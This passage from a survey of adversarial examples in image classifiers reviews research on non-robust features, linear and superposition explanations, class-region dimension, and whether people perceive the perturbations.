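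The finding is also compatible with the evidence that adversarial inputs lie outside the ordinary data. Dogs and the faint patterns of frogs both occur in the data, but they may almost never occur in the same picture.

### How the information gets into the perturbation

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments. One commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might simply be copying the first, a process known as distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the second network comes to use the same features as the first, but argue that it would do badly on new pictures if those features were useless there. The experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the perturbations are not simply passing on the first network's weights.

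A linear classifier for two classes shows how this copying works. If training starts from zero weights, each step adds multiples of the training pictures to the weights, positive for one class and negative for the other, so the final weight vector w is a weighted sum of those pictures. The most effective L2 attack towards a label t = ±1 adds εtw/‖w‖ to a picture, so the perturbation is a faint copy of that sum.

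Now give n pictures random labels tᵢ, perturb each one towards its label and train a new classifier on the result. Its first training step moves the weights in the direction

> Σ tᵢxᵢ + nε w/‖w‖.

The pictures xᵢ enter the first term with random signs and mostly cancel, so the length of that term grows only like √n. The perturbations add up, so the second term grows like n. With enough pictures, the new weights point in almost the same direction as the old ones, and the new classifier gives nearly the same answers as the old one, even though it never saw a reliable label.

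*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a comparable result for networks with one hidden layer. If the training inputs are at right angles to one another and some further mild conditions hold, the network that learns from the perturbations has the same decision boundary as one trained on correctly labelled data, except in certain regions. A second 2024 paper by the same researchers extends the theory to any data distribution but requires very wide networks. Neither result covers the deep networks in the experiments. The same experiments might also be explained by interference between features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

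### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples with no such content. An ordinary attack changes a picture x to reduce the target network's loss L(f, x, t) for the wrong class t. A step that makes a dog look like an aeroplane to the network may also make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten further networks fᵢ and minimised

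> L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the correct class. The second term favours perturbations that leave the other ten networks' answers correct. He then measured transfer to a freshly trained network and repeated the next-class experiment.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new network | After training on the examples: correct class | After training on the examples: next class |
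|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on them learned to associate the visible objects with the shifted labels and learned almost nothing from the perturbations. Patterns peculiar to one network can therefore make it fail on slightly altered versions of almost every picture.

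Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no fragile patterns to find and the vulnerability comes from overfitting to wrong labels. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule distinguishes black from white under any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But when a deep network was trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

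Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so better training that removes only the accidental faults will not make networks robust. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since networks learn nothing from the examples that do not transfer. In the original paper, they had trained networks of five designs on next-class pictures made with one network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples.

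One part of the reply is less secure. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if perturbations carried only a slight trace of useful features, the second network would mostly learn to match the visible objects with their shifted labels. It did not in their experiment, but when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ordinary L∞ attack, the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct class 23.7%. The network still learned something from the perturbations, since its accuracy was more than twice what guessing would give, but whether it learns more from them or from the visible objects seems to depend on the attack.

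The formal definition is also weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on all the data but takes different values at points very close to the data. Goh (2019) raised a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*: adding a fragile but useless feature to a robust and useful one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows this, but point out that such a mixture would fail the next-class experiment, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the useful part would still point to the wrong label.

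Nakkiran notes that swapping the roles of the labels turns that experiment into an attack on training data. If someone perturbs every cat in the training set towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", a network learns to associate deer patterns with "cat". If every class is shifted this way, then going by the original figures, the network would give the shifted label for 43.7% of ordinary pictures, even though each training picture looks normal and has the correct label.

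### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues question whether patterns that help only one kind of training are real features. If someone stamped a mark on every picture of a class, a classifier would learn to use the mark even though it carries no information about the objects. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns without labels.

They tested this with three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar summaries to altered versions of the same picture, masked modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. They used each method to train networks on pictures matched to a robust or an ordinary supervised network, much as in the filtering experiment, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the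 same method's accuracy with the original pictures.

For CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across the methods was 0.791 with the robust features and 0.307 with the non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.141 under diffusion training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

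The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the patterns are far from universal, but it may be too severe a test of whether they carry information. In the non-robust pictures, the visible object usually comes from the randomly chosen starting picture and is unrelated to the label. A method that learns without labels is likely to represent that object rather than preserve a faint pattern. The linear classifier must then predict the label from a summary that may have discarded the only evidence for it. The robust pictures don't have this problem, because their visible content matches their labels. The experiment also left out the pictures with perturbations and wrong labels, which provide the most direct evidence that perturbations are informative.

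The poor transfer between methods does limit Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer. They expected any two models to learn similar non-robust features, but this seems to hold mainly for models with the same training objective. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model might not learn every useful pattern in its data, and that some patterns might be learnable only by certain model designs.

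None of these experiments measures how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability depends on useful features. The 43.7% accuracy measures only how much a second network can learn from the perturbations. The filtering experiment comes closer, because it tested a new network after filtering intended to remove the non-robust features. Attacks at the larger budget still reduced that network's accuracy from 85.40% to 21.85%. Some fragile but useful patterns may have survived the filtering, or ordinary training may have introduced faults of its own, as it did with Nakkiran's black and white pictures.

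## What inside a network lets a small change alter its answer?

A small change can alter a network's answer because the network adds up thousands of numbers, and an attacker can push nearly all of them in the same direction. Non-robust features and training faults explain what an attacker exploits, but not how a change of a few brightness steps grows large enough inside the network to decide the outcome. Researchers have looked for the mechanism in the arithmetic of weighted sums, the way networks store features, and the shape of the region a network assigns to each class.

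### Many small changes in one sum

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to an input x, the sum changes from w · x to w · x + w · η, where w is the list of weights. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attacker does best by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014, the sum then rises by

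> εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights all have the same size m and the budget ε is the usual 8/255, changes aligned with the signs of the weights add up to about 96m. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most would cancel, and the typical total would be εm√n, or about 1.7m. The aligned total is larger by a factor of √3072, or about 55. How much a shift of 96m matters depends on how much the weighted sum varies between ordinary inputs. If the pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 14m. The aligned change would then move the sum by about seven standard deviations, and the random change would typically move it by about an eighth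 of one.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, as if the whole network were a single weighted sum. With ε set to 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassify 89.4% of digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such a crude step should often fail against a highly non-linear network, so its success suggests that this one was close to linear. When the researchers gradually increased ε for one digit, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is further evidence against the idea that mistakes are scattered like the rational numbers.

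The account also explains why training on random noise protects a network less well than adversarial training. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum, so noisy training images seldom expose the network's weakness. A maxout network trained with random changes of ±0.25 to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. A larger maxout network trained on fast gradient sign examples misclassified 17.9%.

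### What the arithmetic leaves out

The ordinary evidence for a class goes through the same weighted sum and can also grow with n. If all the weights are positive, the sum measures the picture's total brightness, and brightening every value by 8 steps still adds 96m. But photographs differ in average brightness by far more than 8 steps, so this shift would seldom change the answer. High dimension makes a large aligned change possible, but a linear classifier is fragile only if ordinary images vary little along its weights. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black or half-white pictures was robust because those pictures varied widely along its weights.

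Adversarial training produces much more robust networks from the same kinds of linear unit, so these units don't make a network fragile by themselves. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step. The extra steps wouldn't help if a network were exactly linear, so its curvature must matter as well.

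Changing the type of unit can lower a network's confidence in its mistakes. An RBF network can't keep responding more strongly as an input moves away from its stored patterns. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, such units generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks, but those networks could not fit their training data well. The researchers also say that linearity does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes.

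### More features than dimensions

The linear account doesn't say which directions a trained network will be sensitive to. Superposition offers one answer. The activations of a layer are a list of d numbers, and many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction vᵢ in that d-dimensional space. If the network stores more than d features, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose each direction has length 1 and feature i is active to a degree aᵢ. A later layer that reads feature j by taking the dot product of the activations with vⱼ gets

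> aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The second term is interference. An ordinary input activates few features at once, so the interference is usually small, and the network can learn a negative bias that suppresses it. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the changes so that their effects on feature j add up.

Suppose a network spreads 100 features as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, so that the dot product of two feature directions is typically about 0.2 in size. An attacker can then shift the reading of one feature without changing that feature itself. Changing each of the other 99 features by about 0.05, always in the direction that helps, makes a change of length 0.5 and shifts the reading by about 1, which is as much as switching the target feature fully on. The small effects add up as they do in the linear account, with features in place of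 pixels and their overlaps in place of weights.

### Adjusting superposition in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea on small artificial networks whose features the researchers knew in advance. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct the original values. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. When features are seldom active together, overlaps do little harm on average and the network stores more features. They trained 30 networks, with features active between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked them with perturbations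 a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped at the stage where features share dimensions in opposite pairs.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this does not test superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because fewer active features give an attacker fewer routes through the network. They also tested the reverse direction, using adversarial training to make networks less vulnerable. At a given sparsity, this reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well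 as their number.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can recompute the true label after any perturbation. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into a few hidden units and uses those units to score each class. When there were as many hidden units as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions for the classes. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers found no perturbation that changed this network's answer without changing the true one.

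With only two hidden units, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also give the network more ways to be wrong, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with five units had 33.5% robust accuracy with 20 classes.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best L2 attack on such a network. To raise the score of class b relative to class a, the attacker should change the i-th input number in proportion to

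> vᵢ · (w_b − w_a),

where vᵢ is the direction in which that number moves the hidden units, and w_a and w_b are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. The perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would mean the same direction. The match is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network, the gradient that the attack follows is built from these same vectors.

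Their results on transfer are more informative. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and attacks made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When classes tended to be active in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and transfer reached 98%. Even if one arrangement was a rotated copy of another, the best attack stayed the same, because rotation doesn't change the dot products.

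Interference adds to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, because two networks that rely on the same useful patterns can still fail on different perturbations if the patterns overlap differently inside them. Interference is also compatible with the experiment on mislabelled pictures, since a perturbation that works through overlaps has to activate other features that are themselves useful.

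### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. Gorton and Lewis trained them on several versions of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, that differed in the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition in those networks.

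The evidence is indirect. Activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis also had to change the network's robustness, because no method exists for changing superposition directly in a real network. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show how much of ResNet18's vulnerability comes from superposition.

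Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in ResNet18's last stage. Clean images activated 126 on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351, which is what we would expect if the attack works by activating many interfering features. But images altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. They suggest that attacks with many steps are better at exploiting interference that accumulates through the layers.

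Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition, and found that it does so only sometimes. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they calculated an effective number of features,

> F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Adversarial training reduced F when the task was hard for the size of the network. When the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, F increased even though the network became more robust. The pattern held for several network designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

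Bereska and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. Interference between features could still contribute to it, because F is only a count of features and doesn't measure how their directions overlap. But the results make it risky to generalise from ResNet18 and weaken Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

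Stevinson and colleagues studied interference in image classifiers more directly by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that changed the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers compared such side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. The table shows the correlation between observed and predicted effects, and the accuracy under an L∞ attack with a budget of 2/255.

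| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with predicted side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Interference in the last layer strongly shaped the attacks when the layer was narrow, but widening it hardly improved the vision transformer's accuracy under attack. With ten units for ten classes, each class can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. This was enough to protect the artificial networks, but the vision transformer still failed on most attacked images. Stevinson and colleagues take its nearly constant accuracy as evidence that a lack of capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. This result also suggests that most of the vulnerability arises outside the last layer, perhaps from interference between unlabelled features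 in earlier layers.

The claim is only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. The linear MNIST classifiers of 2013 were vulnerable even though 784 pixel dimensions left plenty of room for ten class directions, which suggests that adversarial examples can arise without superposition.

### The region assigned to each class

Salvatore and colleagues studied which inputs a network assigns to each class, rather than what happens inside it. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all images x for which

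> p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They argue that this set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that networks confidently classify random noise as objects. A CIFAR-10 network given 1,000 images of Gaussian noise assigned some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of them. An RBF network tested on Gaussian noise in the MNIST format never did so.

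To sample a perceptual manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, stopping when it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways. The participation ratio is

> (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

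The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of a set of images by comparing each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability t⁻ᵈ. For t = 2, this probability is one in four on a flat surface, where d = 2, but about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The estimate is too low for high-dimensional sets unless the sample is enormous, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound for the networks.

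The table compares these sets with natural photographs of the same classes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is the undefended one on the RobustBench leaderboard. CLIP learned to match images with captions instead of fixed labels, so its set contains the images whose similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" is at least 0.6.

| Model | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, model | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
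|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 2,650 of 3,072 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | over 135,000 of 150,528 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

(The participation ratio of 10 is well below the 98 directions that explain 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, because it gives most weight to the few directions with the largest variance.)

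Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still looked like static, but some samples from one with 71.07% were recognisable. These came from its lowest-dimensional classes: horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80). The noise images also had to be changed more to reach the perceptual manifolds of the more robust networks.

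### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, all of these sets have the full 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike. A network's output is continuous, so any image that exceeds the 0.9 confidence threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed it. The two measures therefore describe the spread of a particular sample, and that spread depends on how the researchers draw the sample.

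A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. If the noise needs only a slight adjustment before the network classifies it as a cat, the adjusted images will keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions. Small adversarial changes to photographs of dogs would almost certainly give a figure close to 10, even though the resulting images would belong to the same perceptual manifold. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects the fact that almost every noise image is near one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. That fact is important, but it is nearly the same as the vulnerability that the dimension is supposed to explain.

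The same problem affects the comparison across networks. The farther the noise images have to move to reach a class, the less the final images resemble evenly spread noise, so the sampling method itself links distance and participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from photographs correlate strongly with those measured from noise. This supports using noise to measure distance, but not dimension.

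The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human side includes only photographs from a dataset, while people also recognise cats in drawings, tinted pictures and photographs with noise in every pixel. For CLIP, the threshold of 0.6 excludes most of the photographs that a phrase describes, since real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a matching phrase and white noise scores about 0.25. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as real phrases. The CLIP experiment shows that an attacker can start from noise and reach scores far above those of real photographs, whether or not the text means anything.

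Salvatore and colleagues support a causal link with a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

> (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The distance itself therefore fell from about 22 to about 7, which is still four times the longest perturbation that the usual L∞ budget allows. Size also matters as much as dimension. With R = 0.1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be about as far away as a single point.

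High-dimensional class regions do not always make a classifier fragile. The classifier that checks only the brightness of one pixel resists most L∞ attacks on pictures spread evenly across the input space, yet each of its classes fills half of that space and has a participation ratio of about 3,071. Salvatore and colleagues may still be right that a robust classifier of natural objects needs much smaller regions. Testing this would require shrinking the regions directly and checking whether the classifier becomes more robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained to have smaller regions.

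### Rivals or descriptions at different levels?

The three accounts are largely compatible, because they describe the same failure at different levels. The linear account describes how changes to many pixels add up. Superposition is one possible reason a network is sensitive to combinations of pixels that mean nothing to a person. The perceptual manifold account describes the result across the whole space of images, where such combinations can make the network confidently assign almost any input to almost any class.

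These explanations conflict when their supporters claim to have found the main cause, because each implies a different remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend developing training methods for less linear models. Gorton and Lewis's account implies reducing interference, which would also reduce the network's capacity. Salvatore and colleagues would reduce the dimension of each class's region.

The clearest causal evidence comes from small artificial networks, where researchers can control superposition. For full-scale image classifiers, most of the evidence comes from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training changes a network's gradients, features and class regions together, so researchers can't tell from the comparison which of these changes made the network robust.

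## Can people tell the altered inputs from the originals?

People rarely notice when an attacker changes a photograph by one brightness step per pixel value, although a change of that size can make an ordinary network misclassify it. Most people notice a change of four steps, the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet, but they can still name the object when the change is much larger. They reliably change their answer only when the perturbation adds visible features of another object, which attacks on ordinary networks seldom do.

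"Looks the same to a person" can mean that the viewer doesn't notice any change, that the viewer still names the object correctly, or that the change has no influence on the viewer. Each of these needs a separate experiment, because a viewer may see grain all over a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog, or may notice nothing and yet be slightly more inclined to see a cat.

### Noticing the change

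Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds contained perturbations. Each person judged 50 images one at a time: ten photographs, each in its original form and with L∞ perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. People almost always missed the smallest change, but they flagged most images at 4 steps and over 80% at 8 steps.

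Ordinary networks of the two designs used to make the perturbations were 74% and 77% accurate on clean bird photographs. At a budget of one step, their accuracy fell below 0.2%.

The participants had seen examples of altered images and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably miss more. But they could not compare an image side by side with its original, which is the stricter test Gilmer and colleagues had in mind when they defined an indistinguishable perturbation. In that comparison, people might notice even a one-step change.

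### Naming the object in a hurry

People with plenty of time make so few mistakes that a small effect of a perturbation would be hard to measure. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then interrupted the viewer's processing with a rapid series of random patterns. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat".

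The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32 steps, which is easy to see. The researchers optimised them against ten networks at once so that they would transfer well, and added a layer to each network that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps its size and texture but destroys its alignment with the picture. These upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

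With dogs and cats, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on the control images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the perturbed images than on the control images. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66.

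To test whether the perturbation caused more errors simply by spoiling the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed by 40 steps towards "dog" or "cat". More than half the time, people chose the label that the perturbation favoured, so it influenced which mistake they made. The bias was clear only in quick answers.

Elsayed and colleagues report that their perturbations generally do not fool people who have no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the dog and cat test without a limit and found an error rate of 13.5% for images with 32-step perturbations, compared with 8.9% for the control images. They point out that the perturbation may have hidden parts of the animal that people use to tell dogs from cats.

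### A small bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself could not determine the answer. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices matching the networks' predictions exceeded 50%, averaged over all perturbation sizes and classes.

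| Original photograph | The two perturbations | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | Towards "cat"; away from "cat" | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object | Towards "cat"; the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object | Towards "cat"; towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The first two comparisons have alternative explanations. A perturbation away from "cat" might just blur the cat, and a mirrored perturbation distorts the picture less visibly than the same perturbation unmirrored. The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is harder to explain away, because people saw the same pair of images each time but their preference changed with whether they were asked about cats or trucks.

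At 2 steps, people in the cat and truck experiment gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, as they would if the perturbation determined 4% of their answers and they guessed the rest. A network not used to make the perturbations gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to the perturbation determining about 71% of its answers. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

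The account of non-robust features needs one modification, because people seem to be faintly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks rely on. The effect is far too weak to change what they see. They are more sensitive to some networks' patterns than to others'. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people perturbations from two kinds of network side by side. People strongly preferred those from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image directly, to those from a convolutional network (d = 0.91). The preferred perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

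Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict a machine's label for a wide range of adversarial images, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and possible answers the experimenter chose. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell almost to chance. They suggest that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Their criticism concerns whether people can match a machine's label, so it does not rule out the much smaller bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

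### Perturbations that change what people see

These perturbations came from attacks on networks that were mostly not robust. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks instead. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

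These perturbations are large by benchmark standards. The images have 150,528 values, so a length of 30 means a typical change of about 20 steps per value. That length is about five times the maximum that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows, though well below 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. For the most effective network, people's chance of choosing the target reached 10% at a length of about 9, which also exceeds that budget. Smaller perturbations might be enough with a better attack, because researchers can only search for attacks on human vision using networks that resemble it imperfectly.

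It is debatable whether such images fool people. A frog with enough dog-like detail painted over it may now effectively be a picture of a dog. Viewers who no longer give the original label are mistaken under the corrupted-instance definition, but under the error-region definition they can't be wrong if the true label is whatever people see. The experiment does show that a change with an L2 length of 30 can alter a picture's meaning, even though random noise of that length leaves people's answers unchanged.

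Adversarial training probably has this effect because it stops a network from relying on many of the patterns that people hardly use. An attacker then has to change patterns that people do use. This explanation also fits the recognisable samples that some robust networks produce. But the match with human vision is only partial. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. These pictures were not small perturbations of photographs. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture by choosing between the two labels.

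Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, whereas the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The average for the four classifiers had to be about 50%, since every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers in a pair. People could still have usually sided with one particular classifier, but they did not. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often.

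### When the object changes and the answer does not

A classifier can also fail by giving the same output after a change that people consider decisive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, then uses some of those numbers as class scores and leaves the rest unused. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A similar attack worked, approximately, on a standard network that cannot run backwards.

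The researchers blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all of it. However, their attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so it could replace the whole picture.

Tramèr and colleagues showed the same failure within the budgets used for MNIST. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the digit of another class that came closest after small shifts and rotations, then moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

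| L∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | New label, automatic changes | New label, changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One classifier had a certificate for 87% of the test digits, meaning a proof that no change within the limit of 0.4 could alter its answer on those digits. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggests, but it agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label even when the altered digit looks like something else to people.

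Networks defended against ordinary attacks were more likely to miss changes that led people to relabel a digit. Jacobsen (2019) had also found this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. On the digits that people relabelled at a perturbation budget of 0.4, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget agreed with people 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network.

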